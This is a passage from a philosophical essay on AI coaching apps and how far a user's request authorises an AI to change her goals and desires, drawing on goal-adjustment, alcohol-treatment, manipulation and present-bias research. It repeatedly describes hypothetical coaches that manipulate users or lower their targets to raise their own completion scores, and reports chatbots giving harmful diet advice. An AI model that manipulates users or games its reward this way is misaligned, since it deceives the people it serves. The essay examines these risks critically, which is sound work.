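People answering the Goal Adjustment Scale, a questionnaire, imagine that they must abandon something that matters to them. They then rate how far they agree with statements such as, in the examples given in *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013), that they find it easy to put less effort into it and that they turn to new goals. The original research, *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (2003), compared such answers with wellbeing in 115 students, 120 younger and older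 adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. Some of those parents had presumably had to give up plans through no fault of their own, and telling them to persist with those plans would have been cruel.

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent analysis, combined 235 studies and found a weaker link between disengaging from a goal and good outcomes than one might expect. The table shows the average correlations. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common.

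| Tendency | Wellbeing | Distress | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let go of goals | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| To take up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 |
| To be flexible in general | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who find it easy to let go of goals are slightly less distressed, but they are no happier (the estimate of −0.03 is indistinguishable from zero) and they make less progress. Ease of letting go explains only about 1.4% of the variation in distress. Taking up new goals is more strongly linked to wellbeing, explaining between 6 and 7% of the variation. An earlier meta-analysis also found a weaker correlation for letting go (0.08) than for taking up new goals (0.19).

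The first row of the table is uncomfortably close to what the satisfaction shortcut would produce, because a coach that talked the walker out of her goal would also leave her less distressed and further from 8,000 steps. If she can't walk that far, the second row suggests the coach should help her find something else to do, rather than only reassure her that it doesn't matter.

Riddell and colleagues describe several ways of doing this. She could scale back the original goal, find another route to the same deeper goal, such as swimming for her health, or choose a new deeper goal. Having an alternative may also make it easier to let go of the original goal. The review *You have to let go sometimes* describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter in which people high in optimism and self-mastery gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams when they had another task to turn to.

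Riddell and colleagues rate the accumulated evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36% of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment, and results varied a great deal between studies. Cheerful people may simply find it easier to start new things, since optimism has a correlation of 0.41 with taking up new goals. However, the link between new goals and wellbeing was 0.29 in the longitudinal and experimental studies alone, about as strong as in the full set of studies.

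A bigger problem for coaching is that the questionnaire only covers goals that people already have to stop pursuing. The walker and her coach still need to find out whether 8,000 steps is such a goal. The research can't be used to decide this, and a coach is a poor judge of it if its score improves when she accepts an easier plan.

### Abstinence or drinking less

People who treat alcohol problems have long argued about what should count as success. Many have regarded abstinence as the ideal, and for some patients it is the only safe goal. *Novel medications for problematic alcohol use* explains that people with advanced liver disease caused by alcohol, such as alcohol-induced hepatitis, should stop drinking completely, because any drinking could lead to acute liver failure.

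But most people can't maintain abstinence after treatment, and many don't want to. In COMBINE, a trial of medicines for alcohol dependence with 1,383 participants, only 36.6% endorsed complete abstinence, even though all had already entered treatment. The Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative (2025), in *Reductions in World Health Organization risk drinking levels*, says that most people with alcohol use disorder don't seek treatment because abstinence isn't their goal. Requiring abstinence can therefore keep away people who would have accepted help to drink less.

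The World Health Organization's risk drinking levels offer another standard. They divide people by the average amount of pure alcohol they drink in a day, with the cut-offs that *Telehealth-Delivered Mindfulness-Based Intervention*, a trial protocol, sets out:

| Risk level | Women, grams a day | Men, grams a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 20 | Up to 40 |
| Moderate | 21–40 | 41–60 |
| High | 41–60 | 61–100 |
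| Very high | Over 60 | Over 100 |

A man who drinks 110 grams of alcohol a day, or nearly eight standard American drinks, is at very high risk. If he cuts down to 55 grams, he drops two levels to moderate risk, though he still has nearly four drinks a day.

On 14 February 2025 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, announced that it would accept a two-level reduction as a primary endpoint in trials of medicines for adults with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder. A primary endpoint is the main result by which researchers judge a treatment. The FDA already accepted abstinence and no heavy drinking days as primary endpoints. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency endorsed outcomes based on fewer heavy drinking days and lower total consumption, according to *Efficacy and safety of transcranial direct current stimulation in alcohol use disorder*.

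Researchers had to show that patients who met the easier standard were better off. *Stability of Drinking Reductions and Long-term Functioning Among Patients with Alcohol Use Disorder* analysed 1,500 people from COMBINE and another large trial, Project MATCH. At the end of treatment, 68% had come down by at least two levels, and 77.7% of those had kept the reduction three years later, or a little over half of all the patients. Patients with these reductions also had better mental health and quality of life. *FDA endorses drinking reductions as valid clinical endpoint in Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), from CASAA at the University of New Mexico, summarises a review that also linked reductions to lower blood pressure, healthier livers, fewer deaths, and health care costs up to 52% lower within a year.

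Most of this evidence is correlational. Patients who cut down may already have been healthier or better supported, and the 68% includes people who stopped drinking altogether. Still, the researchers checked the new standard against results that a drinker can't improve by feeling better about his drinking. A coach that decides in the middle of a chat to count crisps as a vegetable has done no such check. The FDA's process was also public and slow. According to its file on the application, *DDT COA #000110*, the Alcohol Clinical Trials Initiative submitted the first letter exactly six years before the FDA's announcement.

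A coach can't use the FDA's decision to overrule a particular drinker, though. If the man asked for help to stop completely, 55 grams a day is a real improvement, but it isn't the change he asked for. The FDA decided what may count as success in a drug trial, and abstinence still counts. The new endpoint also depends on patients' reports of their own drinking, which a coach can influence more easily than a breath test. If a coach taught the man to leave out the drinks he had while cooking, he could come down a level without drinking any less.

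### Sour grapes and planned contentment

Some revised goals come with a change in what the person wants, and a breath test can't show whether that change was a good one. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's desire shrinks, without his noticing, to fit what he can get, a process Elster called adaptive preference formation.

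Elster contrasted what the fox did with character planning, in which someone recognises her limits and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them. A runner whose hip is wearing out might take up rowing and work at learning to love it. Both she and the fox end up wanting something they can have. Elster thought the fox's way of getting there threatened his autonomy, roughly his control over his own desires, and that character planning did not.

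It is surprisingly hard to say what the difference is. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's book and rejects all of them as they stand:

- The fox's change has causes, whereas the planner's comes from a conscious strategy. But her strategy has causes too.
- The fox's change is unconscious. But so are most changes in what people want, including becoming hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens our autonomy.
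- The planner's higher-order desires guide the change, and the fox's do not. But higher-order desires can themselves be the problem. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that rebellious wish. She might well be more autonomous if she kept it.

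Elster also mentions that people with sour grapes tend to belittle what they can't have, while planners learn to value what they can have, much as one Bloom user came to value gardening. People with sour grapes also tend to give up more than their circumstances require. These signs are useful but don't define the difference, since a planner can misjudge her limits too.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, so the person must be unaware of what explains them. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it because he can't reach them, but the rower can say "I took up rowing because of my hip" and enjoy it as much as before. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences, and argues that character planning leaves them coherent while sour grapes do not. The fox presumably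 still likes ripe grapes in general but makes an exception for the ones above his head.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks critics have been too hard on preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. He argues that many of these preferences are rational and worth pursuing. People's past choices and opportunities influence what they like to eat and which careers they enjoy, and it would be strange to tell them all to distrust their tastes. In Bruckner's view, a person who reflects on an adapted preference and endorses it has good reason to act on it. Some would object that a person who sets her aims very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life. Bruckner resists this objection because it means judging her desires by her potential rather than by her own appraisal of them.

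That seems right in many ordinary cases. It would be insulting to tell a contented gardener that she ought to have wanted to run marathons. But a coach complicates Bruckner's test because it may take part in the reflection. If it has spent a month telling the walker that 4,000 steps is plenty, she may think it over and agree. Bruckner accepts that some reflection is inadequate, and also that requiring full information would ask too much of people. A reasonable condition between the two, which fits Colburn's account, is that she should be able to learn what caused her new preference and still endorse it.

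### A knee, a dull week and a suggestion

Suppose the walker injures her knee and her doctor tells her to avoid long walks for two months. Her coach should lower the target, probably faster than the percentile method would. That method sets each target at the sixth of nine counts, just above her middle one, so she would keep getting targets slightly above her usual level while her knee needs rest. She knows why the goal has changed, and the reason has nothing to do with the coach. If she swims in the meantime, she is also taking up a new goal, which is the better-supported part of goal adjustment. If the knee never recovers, she may come to prefer swimming for good. Elster would have no reason to call that sour grapes, provided she chose it with her knee in mind, since she doesn't need to persuade herself that walking was always overrated.

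After a dull week, an easier target for tomorrow is still sensible. In the worked example, seven days at 3,000 steps brought her target down to 3,000, but four days at 4,200 would bring it back up to 4,200, so the method does little lasting harm if she starts walking again. However, the week is very little evidence about whether she can reach 8,000. The only obstacles were some rain and a lack of enthusiasm, which are roughly what she hired a coach to help with. If she ends the week believing that step counts are for obsessive people, she has overshot in the way Elster describes, and a coach that agreed with her would be helping her give up a goal she could still reach.

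A lower goal is hardest to judge when the coach suggests it. After a month with no improvement, the coach might tell a user that she has mentioned dreading her evening walks several times, that its plan hasn't worked, and that 5,000 steps with a friend at lunchtime might suit her better. She can check all of that against her own memory, and knowing the coach's reasons wouldn't make the suggestion less useful to her. But the coach might also propose 5,000 steps because easier plans raise its completion score, and give her the same explanation about lunchtime. She would then accept the new target for reasons that had little to do with why the coach proposed it.

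Even an honest coach may be unable to tell the walker which of these happened. Training can make easier plans more common without anyone choosing that result or recording why, so the reasons the coach gives may not be the ones that produced its advice. She can still ask herself whether she would want 5,000 steps if she learned that the score had led to the suggestion. If she would, Bruckner's defence applies, and the goal is good for her wherever it came from. If she would go back to 8,000, the coach has changed her goal without giving her a reason she accepts. Practical tests of a revision therefore need to check how the suggestion arose as well as whether she agreed to it.

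## What does the user's request authorise?

The walker asked her coach to change her. A developer could use that fact to defend a coach that influences what its users want:

1. The walker asked the coach to change her habits and desires.
2. Changing someone in a way she asked for respects her autonomy.
3. So the coach may influence her desires.

The argument that a user's request authorises the change has a lot in its favour. Richard Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a seriously ill patient who books a risky operation and signs the consent form. Cutting someone open is normally terrible, but her surgeon seems to do nothing wrong. A request might also distinguish Diana's personal trainer from the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

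But "influence her desires" covers far more than the walker asked for, including making her want to walk less. The argument also leaves out how the coach influences her desires and why she made the request.

### Asking to want more and getting less

Suppose a tennis player agrees to knee surgery so that she can play again. She has consented to the operation and to its goal, playing tennis. If the surgeon decides halfway through that she would be happier without tennis, he can't stop the operation, talk her out of the game while she is still groggy, and call the treatment a success. He would be changing the goal, and she would have to agree to that separately.

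The same distinction applies to the walker's coach:

| What the coach does | Did she agree to the end? | Did she agree to the means? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a walk after lunch | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what she used to enjoy about walking | Yes | Yes |
| Sets 4,500 steps this week, on the way to 8,000 | Yes | Probably, if it tells her that 8,000 is still the goal |
| Tells her, falsely, that all her neighbours walk more than she does | Yes | No |
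| Replaces 8,000 with 4,000 for good | No | No |
| Persuades her that walking is overrated | No | No |

She asked for more motivation, so her request doesn't support the influence in the last row, which leaves her with less. A developer who defends it by saying that she asked for help with her motivation, and that the coach worked on her motivation, is using her request as an excuse.

The user could give the coach wider permission, for example by telling it to set whatever goal is best for her health. The coach would then be allowed to lower her target for the sake of her health, but not to raise its own completion score, because she didn't give permission for that purpose.

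A coach can also ask for new permission, and often it should. If 8,000 steps looks like too much, it can ask whether she would like to aim lower. But her answer may affect the coach's reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant whose reward depends on both the situation and the user's current instruction, and which tries to maximise its total reward across all the instructions it receives. Such an assistant has an incentive to get the user to give easier instructions. If the walker stays at 4,000 steps a day, a coach scored on her progress towards her target could double its score by getting her to ask for 4,000 instead of 8,000, and it would have her consent to the lower target.

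Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that have no preference between instructions. The walker's coach would rank the ways of getting her to 8,000 steps, and separately rank the ways of getting her to 4,000, but it would not compare options across the two lists, so it would have no reason to steer her from one request to the other. They admit that nobody knows how to engineer this at scale.

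### Can someone agree to be manipulated?

Even a coach that pursues the right end may use methods that would normally be objectionable. People do sometimes ask for such methods. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to make him stop wanting cigarettes, and one popular theory holds that manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions hypnosis as a standard illustration, while warning that people wildly exaggerate how well it works. (The evidence that it helps smokers is mixed.)

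If hypnosis worked perfectly, the smoker would lose his craving without weighing any reasons during the session. But he weighed his reasons before he booked it, and the hypnotist is carrying out his decision. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The smoker knows he came to be hypnotised, and why. So it seems he can consent to hypnosis, at least to quit smoking. His consent wouldn't cover the hypnotist also removing his fear of lung cancer so that a relapse wouldn't bother him.

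Flattering exaggeration is harder to agree to, because it depends on the listener not knowing about it. Suppose a trainer says that yours was the best squat he has seen all month. If you know that he says this to everyone, it won't do much for you. But you haven't consented to it unless you know. You could instead agree to exaggeration in general without knowing about each instance, much as the audience at a magic show agrees to be fooled. The walker could tell her coach to exaggerate its praise, and hearing that she had been magnificent would do her little harm. False facts about her progress would be more harmful, since she uses them to decide what to do next. They may not even cheer her up, since the inflated step counts in Zahrt and colleagues' experiment didn't make people feel any better about their activity.

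Praise can be manipulative even when nothing in it is false. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill imagines Vice President Cheney getting an unsure President Bush to approve some policies by telling him that he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. In a companion scene, an adviser gets the same result by telling Bush that looking tough will help him win re-election. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. Cheney plays on an insecurity, whereas the adviser appeals to something Bush wants. A coach might similarly get the walker out of the house by telling her that she is the kind of woman who never makes excuses, or by pointing out that she slept better after last week's walks.

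A method can be manipulative even if it produces a good result. Barnhill describes a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by flirtatiously asking whether he is going to make her beg. The patient is better off, but the nurse has still manipulated him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to be supporting her autonomy, but he would have done better to find another way to help. An AI coach can nearly always find another way, and it rarely has as good an excuse as the friend.

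Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, and their answers affect how much a request can excuse:

- Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still imposes an end on you, because he doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.
- Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't always reject it. Her main example is courtship.
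- Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

On Gibert's view, a request could excuse a lot, because people can waive many of their rights. Renzo's objection also seems weaker if the walker has told her coach to make her feel guilty when she skips a walk, because she has then chosen both whether and how to pursue the goal. So a person can probably consent to some manipulation, as long as she knows what kind it is.

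That condition is hard for a trained system to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and keeps the ones that increase some behaviour. Such an algorithm could end up with messages we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The walker can't have agreed to a method that nobody at the company knows the coach is using.

### Three people who came to love jazz

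Nora Ammann argued in 2023 that whether a change in a person's values is legitimate depends on how it came about. In Ammann's example, three people all come to love jazz, so the merits of jazz can't explain why some of the changes are legitimate and others are not.

Daniel found jazz so boring that he fell asleep at a concert. But he suspected he was missing something, because his friend loved it. He spent several weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and gradually came to love it too. Elsa joined a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members appreciate it. Finley had no particular view of jazz until a recommendation algorithm began showing Finley videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley was obsessed.

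Ammann's test is how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, halt or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then took away her control. Finley's case is in between. The algorithm was nothing like a cult, but it served the company's interests more than Finley's and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

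The walker begins like Daniel, because she went looking for the change. She may become more like Finley if the coach decides what she sees and she only responds to it. She can close the app at any time, but she will do so only if she notices that something is wrong, and a coach that soothes her makes her less likely to notice. Ammann's test should therefore include whether she can see where the process is taking her.

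People can also have good reasons to give up the power to stop, as when someone hands over her car keys before a party. Ammann concedes that the test will rule out some changes people would have been glad of, but accepts this because the alternative seems more dangerous.

Ammann is equally worried about systems that prevent legitimate change. This worry draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure crowds out the richer value it was supposed to represent. Because what we value guides what we notice, the walker who adopts a step count may stop noticing the canal, or the neighbour she used to chat with, since neither affects the number. She then loses the experiences that could have shown her that the number was leaving something out. A coach could get her to 8,000 steps this way and make her care intensely about steps, when she had asked to want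 to walk.

### Wanting something you can't yet describe

The walker may not be able to say what wanting to walk would be like. She has seen friends come home from a wet hill in a good mood, and she would like to feel the same. This makes it hard to say exactly what she asked for.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's suspicion about jazz is a reason of this kind. The philosopher L. A. Paul emphasises that such changes are hard to assess rationally, because a person doesn't yet have the values she would later judge them by. Callard argues that people can still develop a value rationally, by working towards it over time.

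On Callard's account, then, the walker has a real reason to try even though her request is vague, and a coach shouldn't refuse to start until she makes it precise. But the coach can't decide for her what the request means, either. If it told her after a week that the pleasant feeling she gets from closing her activity ring is the love of walking, she wouldn't know enough to contradict it. Ammann's account suggests going in small steps and letting her change direction after each one. She can say that Tuesday's walk along the main road was horrible without having to describe her final goal.

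Pettigrew gives a more specific idea of what the coach might do. He describes Holt, who never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Raising the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, but that attention leaves Holt room to make up their own mind. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive come to seem like part of forming a bond, and Holt comes to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, despite the pressure behind the first.

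He contrasts Holt with someone who learned self-denial as protection from a family that punished them for wanting anything. A coach can likewise get the walker outdoors and ask her what she noticed, or it can make her dread disappointing a cartoon bee. She might walk just as far either way, but only the first gives her much chance to find out whether she likes walking. If the coach asks honestly, it risks her finding that she doesn't.

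### Why later approval proves little

A developer can't reliably settle these questions by asking the walker at the end whether she is glad of what the coach did, because her approval may itself be an effect of the coach's influence. Influence led Alice to approve of being soothed, and Elsa presumably approves of the cult.

A user's approval is evidence of good coaching only if good coaching produces approval more often than the shortcut does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coach is equally likely to have helped a user or merely soothed her, and that 80% of the users it helps approve afterwards, compared with 95% of those it soothes. Her approval then raises the chance that it merely soothed her from 50% to about 54%. Figures like these aren't far-fetched, because people often find being helped more irritating than being soothed.

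Even a person's considered endorsement doesn't fully solve the problem. Pettigrew's self-denying person endorses their altruism on reflection and acts on it consistently. Pettigrew still thinks it would be wrong to accept an ornament they offered as a gift, though less wrong than taking it without an offer.

One reply is that education does the same. A teacher makes a bored fifteen-year-old read *King Lear*, and thirty years later the pupil is grateful, partly because the teacher helped form the taste by which he now judges the lessons. If producing approval of one's own influence were a sign of wrongdoing, we would have to condemn most schools and nearly all parents.

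The reply shows that manufactured approval doesn't count against an influence, but not that it counts in favour of one. We don't normally defend schools just by pointing out that their graduates approve of them. A decent school also teaches pupils to argue and exposes them to books and teachers with conflicting views. Its pupils can use what they learned there to decide that it was a bad school, and plenty do. When a school tries to prevent this, we call it indoctrination, even if its graduates are happy.

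A coach could meet the same standard, but it usually talks to its user alone, and she may hear no other opinion about her walking. Pettigrew thinks people need access to alternative ways of thinking to form preferences freely. The walker's eventual approval would therefore mean more if the coach told her what its critics would say, or encouraged her to talk to a friend about her goal.

### When the request itself is the problem

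The walker's request is sensible, but the argument from the user's request would apply equally to one that is not. Suppose someone with an eating disorder asks a coach for a stricter diet. She is sincere, she may want to want less food, and she would be satisfied if the coach agreed.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, had reported that it advised her on losing weight, including by keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and weighing herself regularly. That advice is fairly ordinary for someone whose doctor has told them to lose weight, but it is dangerous for many of the people Tessa was meant to help. A coach therefore can't judge a request for a diet without knowing something about the person asking.

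The problem outlasted Tessa. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that ChatGPT had supplied an extreme fasting plan and a list of appetite-suppressing drugs to a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl unhappy with her appearance. The group was looking for failures, so we can't infer from its report how often real users receive such answers. We also can't infer how newer models behave.

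Pettigrew's surgery example suggests why the request carries less authority here. He imagines that the patient chose the risky operation because everyone around her had taught her that only productive lives have value. The preference is really hers, but she formed it without the resources to question it, and he thinks her consent is not fully effective. An eating disorder is an illness, not an ideology, but it can also shape what a person wants and how she judges that desire.

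This reasoning would go too far if a coach treated every ambitious goal as a symptom. Such a coach would be useless, and insulting to people who had thought carefully about what they wanted. A good reason to refuse a request also doesn't permit a coach to change the person secretly. It can decline to write the diet, explain why and suggest that she speak to a clinician. If it pretended to agree and then quietly tried to change her attitude to food, it would be influencing her without being asked to.

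### Goals that nobody stated

Some researchers want assistants to work out people's goals without asking what they are. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tested Tempo, a system that took screenshots of 14 people's computer use for a week. The participants first answered questions about their circumstances and priorities. Tempo then grouped small actions into activities, and activities into long-term goals. Participants rated 80% of the goals as at least somewhat accurate, and one was surprised by what Tempo had inferred.

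The researchers also built a prototype coach on top of Tempo. When Sapkota tried it before a deadline, it observed that research was crowding out personal relationships, and suggested calling someone back home for 15 minutes before ordering late-night food. That is a nice suggestion, but when a coach acts on an inferred goal, the user hasn't asked for the change. Behaviour is an especially poor guide to what coaching clients want, because they come to coaching disliking what they usually do. A system that watched the walker's evenings might wrongly conclude that she wanted to spend them watching television.

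Asking users to confirm the goals helps less than one would hope. Sapkota and colleagues found that several participants accepted a goal without checking the evidence because they found it validating. They compare this to the Barnum effect, in which people think a vague personality description is uniquely about them. One participant could tell that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the system to generate options to choose from. A coach that did this would be helping to write the request that is supposed to authorise its influence.

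Tempo does have some useful protections. Users can trace a goal back to the actions behind it, and 93% said this view was transparent enough, compared with 43% for a view that showed only the screenshots. They can also rewrite a goal in their own words, and the system can't change the new wording unless they tell it to. Under the same rule, a coach couldn't lower the walker's goal from 8,000 steps to 6,000 without being told to.

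### The norms of the job

Requests can be vague, harmful or missing, and even a clear one doesn't list every method the coach may use. One response is to consider what the user would want if she knew more. This works well if she has made a mistake, such as believing her doctor recommended 8,000 steps when he recommended 5,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle cases where her values themselves change. Someone who has come to love walking isn't necessarily better informed than she was before.

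One proposal is that an AI system should follow the norms of its role. A general assistant should therefore act as a good assistant would, without presuming to know exactly what a person wants or claiming to know the best answer to a hard choice. A good assistant also recognises that someone's immediate request can conflict with the values behind it, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them.

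For a coach, such norms could cover what the request leaves out. The walker never asked her coach not to lie about her step count, and she shouldn't have to. The norms would also explain why a coach should refuse to write a starvation diet for someone who sincerely wants one. They needn't be the same for every coach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship. Someone who signs up for an app advertised as a drill sergeant, for example, has agreed to some harsh language.

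Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already have a way to train for this. Developers often ask people who rate a chatbot's replies how helpful, harmless or truthful the replies are, rather than which ones they would personally enjoy. They could likewise ask raters whether a reply was good coaching. But the raters would have to recognise good coaching, and Srinivas and colleagues found only weak agreement between experts and users about motivational interviewing.

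It also matters who writes the norms, because a company could define a good coach as one whose users feel good about themselves, which would make the shortcut part of the coach's job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. For a coach, that would presumably include its users and the clinicians who treat them when the coaching goes wrong. Even good norms, such as one forbidding the coach to deceive its user, can't replace the walker's request, because the coach still needs to learn from her whether she would rather walk or swim.

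## Whose word counts when the user later wants to ease off?

Carroll and colleagues also tell a fast-food version of Alice's story. She tells the assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food, then later asks it to disregard that instruction and order her some.

If the assistant orders the food, it may be respecting an adult's decision about her own dinner. It may also be taking the satisfaction shortcut, since a user who gets her burger probably gives better ratings than one who is still hungry after arguing with the assistant. If it refuses, it is either keeping a promise she asked it to make or treating her like a child.

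### Why a run looks better the day before

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what is happening now. Economists often model it by multiplying the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fixed fraction. Suppose Alice also plans to go for a run. The effort on the day counts as 6 against running, the later health benefit counts as 10 in favor, and she halves the value of everything that isn't immediate.

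The day before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she halves both. The run is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2, and she puts it in her calendar. On the day, she counts the effort in full and halves only the benefit. The same run is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she stays at home.

In this model, Alice plans any run whose benefit is greater than its cost, but goes only if half the benefit is greater than the cost. If the benefit is 10, she goes on runs that cost less than 5, plans but skips runs that cost between 5 and 10, and never plans runs that cost more than 10. A coach can therefore influence her answer by choosing when to ask, because if Tuesday's run is one of those she plans but skips, she will agree to it on Monday evening and agree to drop it on Tuesday.

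*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains that economists call people naive if they don't realise their preferences are time-inconsistent, and that a naive person can put off a task indefinitely while always intending to do it soon. Today's run is worth −1 to Alice and tomorrow's is worth 2, so she chooses tomorrow, when she will face the same choice with the same values. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) similarly reports that users in the field of online productivity weakened their behaviour-change regimens over time but expected to strengthen them again imminently. So a user who asks for an easier target "just until Monday" may be sincere and still be a poor judge of what she will do on Monday.

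A sophisticated person knows she will back out and tries to limit what her later self can do. Alice was being sophisticated when she told her assistant to refuse her.

### Changing your mind for a good reason

The coach can't tell from a cancelled run whether Alice gave in to temptation or learned something. If present bias made her cancel, her judgement the day before was the better one, because she was then weighing cost and benefit evenly. But she could cancel without any present bias. She might wake up with a sore knee that raises the cost of running to 11, which makes the run worth 10 − 11 = −1. Or several earlier runs might have taught her that running does her only half the good she expected, which makes it worth 5 − 6 = −1. In all three cases she planned a run, valued it at −1 on the day and cancelled it.

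What a user asks for in advance may help show why she later wants to ease off. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a law paper, contrasts two reasons for giving the future less weight. People who foresee temptation want to bind themselves, for example by keeping no junk food at home or leaving their credit cards behind when they go to a casino. People who discount the future because it is uncertain want flexibility. A coach could therefore offer a new user both options and see which she prefers. But this works only if she knows which problem she has, and people who don't recognise either one are unlikely to pay for binding or flexibility.

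### Tied to the mast

The traditional argument for siding with the user's earlier self comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and they were right to ignore him when he did.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied modern versions of this, which he called self-command. One of his examples was a Denver clinic that treated cocaine addiction. A doctor could write a letter to the state medical board confessing his drug use and leave it with the clinic. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would mail the letter. Because the letter could end his career, the threat of its being sent might keep him off the drug.

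On this view, Alice's assistant should refuse to order the burger. She foresaw the temptation, described it, and told the assistant what to do. Obeying her now would make her first request pointless, since it could only matter when she wanted to go back on it.

But earlier selves aren't always wise. Alice might have made her rule in a panic after seeing a doctor. Always obeying the earlier self would also lead to reward lock-in, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot. A defender of binding can reply that Ulysses asked his crew to ignore his reaction to the song, not everything he might say. If he had shouted that the ship was about to hit a rock, he would have wanted them to listen. People can bind themselves against a particular temptation and still respond to new information.

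### The person who is hungry now

The opposite view is that the coach should follow what the user wants now. Alice is the one who has to eat the salad or go out in the rain, and she may change her mind about dinner without giving a reason. Schelling also discussed a woman who asks her doctor beforehand to refuse her an anaesthetic in childbirth, then begs for it in labour. Many people would find it hard to hold her to her earlier request.

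One problem with this view is that Alice may wish tomorrow morning that the assistant had refused, and she will then be the present Alice. More importantly, if the assistant always follows the latest request, nobody can use it to resist temptation, which many people have good reason to want. It would be strange to defend this rule as respect for Alice's autonomy, since it prevents her from doing something she has freely chosen.

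People who favour the present self can answer that Alice has other ways to bind herself, such as keeping no crisps in the house or asking her sister to nag her. The assistant can remind her what she said and then order the food. That is a reasonable default for someone who only mentioned trying to eat better, but Alice specifically asked for more than a reminder.

### The nobleman's wife

Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as a corrupted later self, not as the man she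 promised. In middle age he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit thought the wife could reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and he is no longer there to ask. That view gives the earlier self less authority than it seems to, because it treats the husband almost as two people, and one person doesn't usually get to run another's life. The middle-aged man also has a claim, particularly if he changed his mind because he had seen land reform go badly rather than because he had come to like the income from his land.

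Perhaps neither self has authority just because it came first or last. Carroll and colleagues compare combining one person's preferences over time to combining the preferences of different people. In their conspiracy example, Bob at first wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he becomes one, he wants it always to show them to him, even if he later stops being one. Asking both Bobs again won't resolve the dispute, because each wants his preference to bind the other.

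We could ask instead what Bob or Alice would want after calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that this test can't be neutral, because requirements such as reflection and full information express second-order desires. Someone who admires spontaneity may not accept that the preferences she would form after calm reflection should decide the matter.

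The main practical problem with giving neither self priority is that somebody else then has to judge between them. The nobleman's wife wasn't neutral, since she would presumably live on the estates too. A coach has the same kind of conflict of interest if it gets a better score when its user accepts an easier goal.

Most disputes between a user and her earlier self are milder than the nobleman's. He lost his ideals for good, so giving him a week to think would not have saved the peasants' land. At nine in the evening Alice still wants to be healthy, and by breakfast she will probably agree with her earlier self again. A short delay could settle many of her disputes without anyone deciding which Alice is the real one.

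### What happens when people bind themselves

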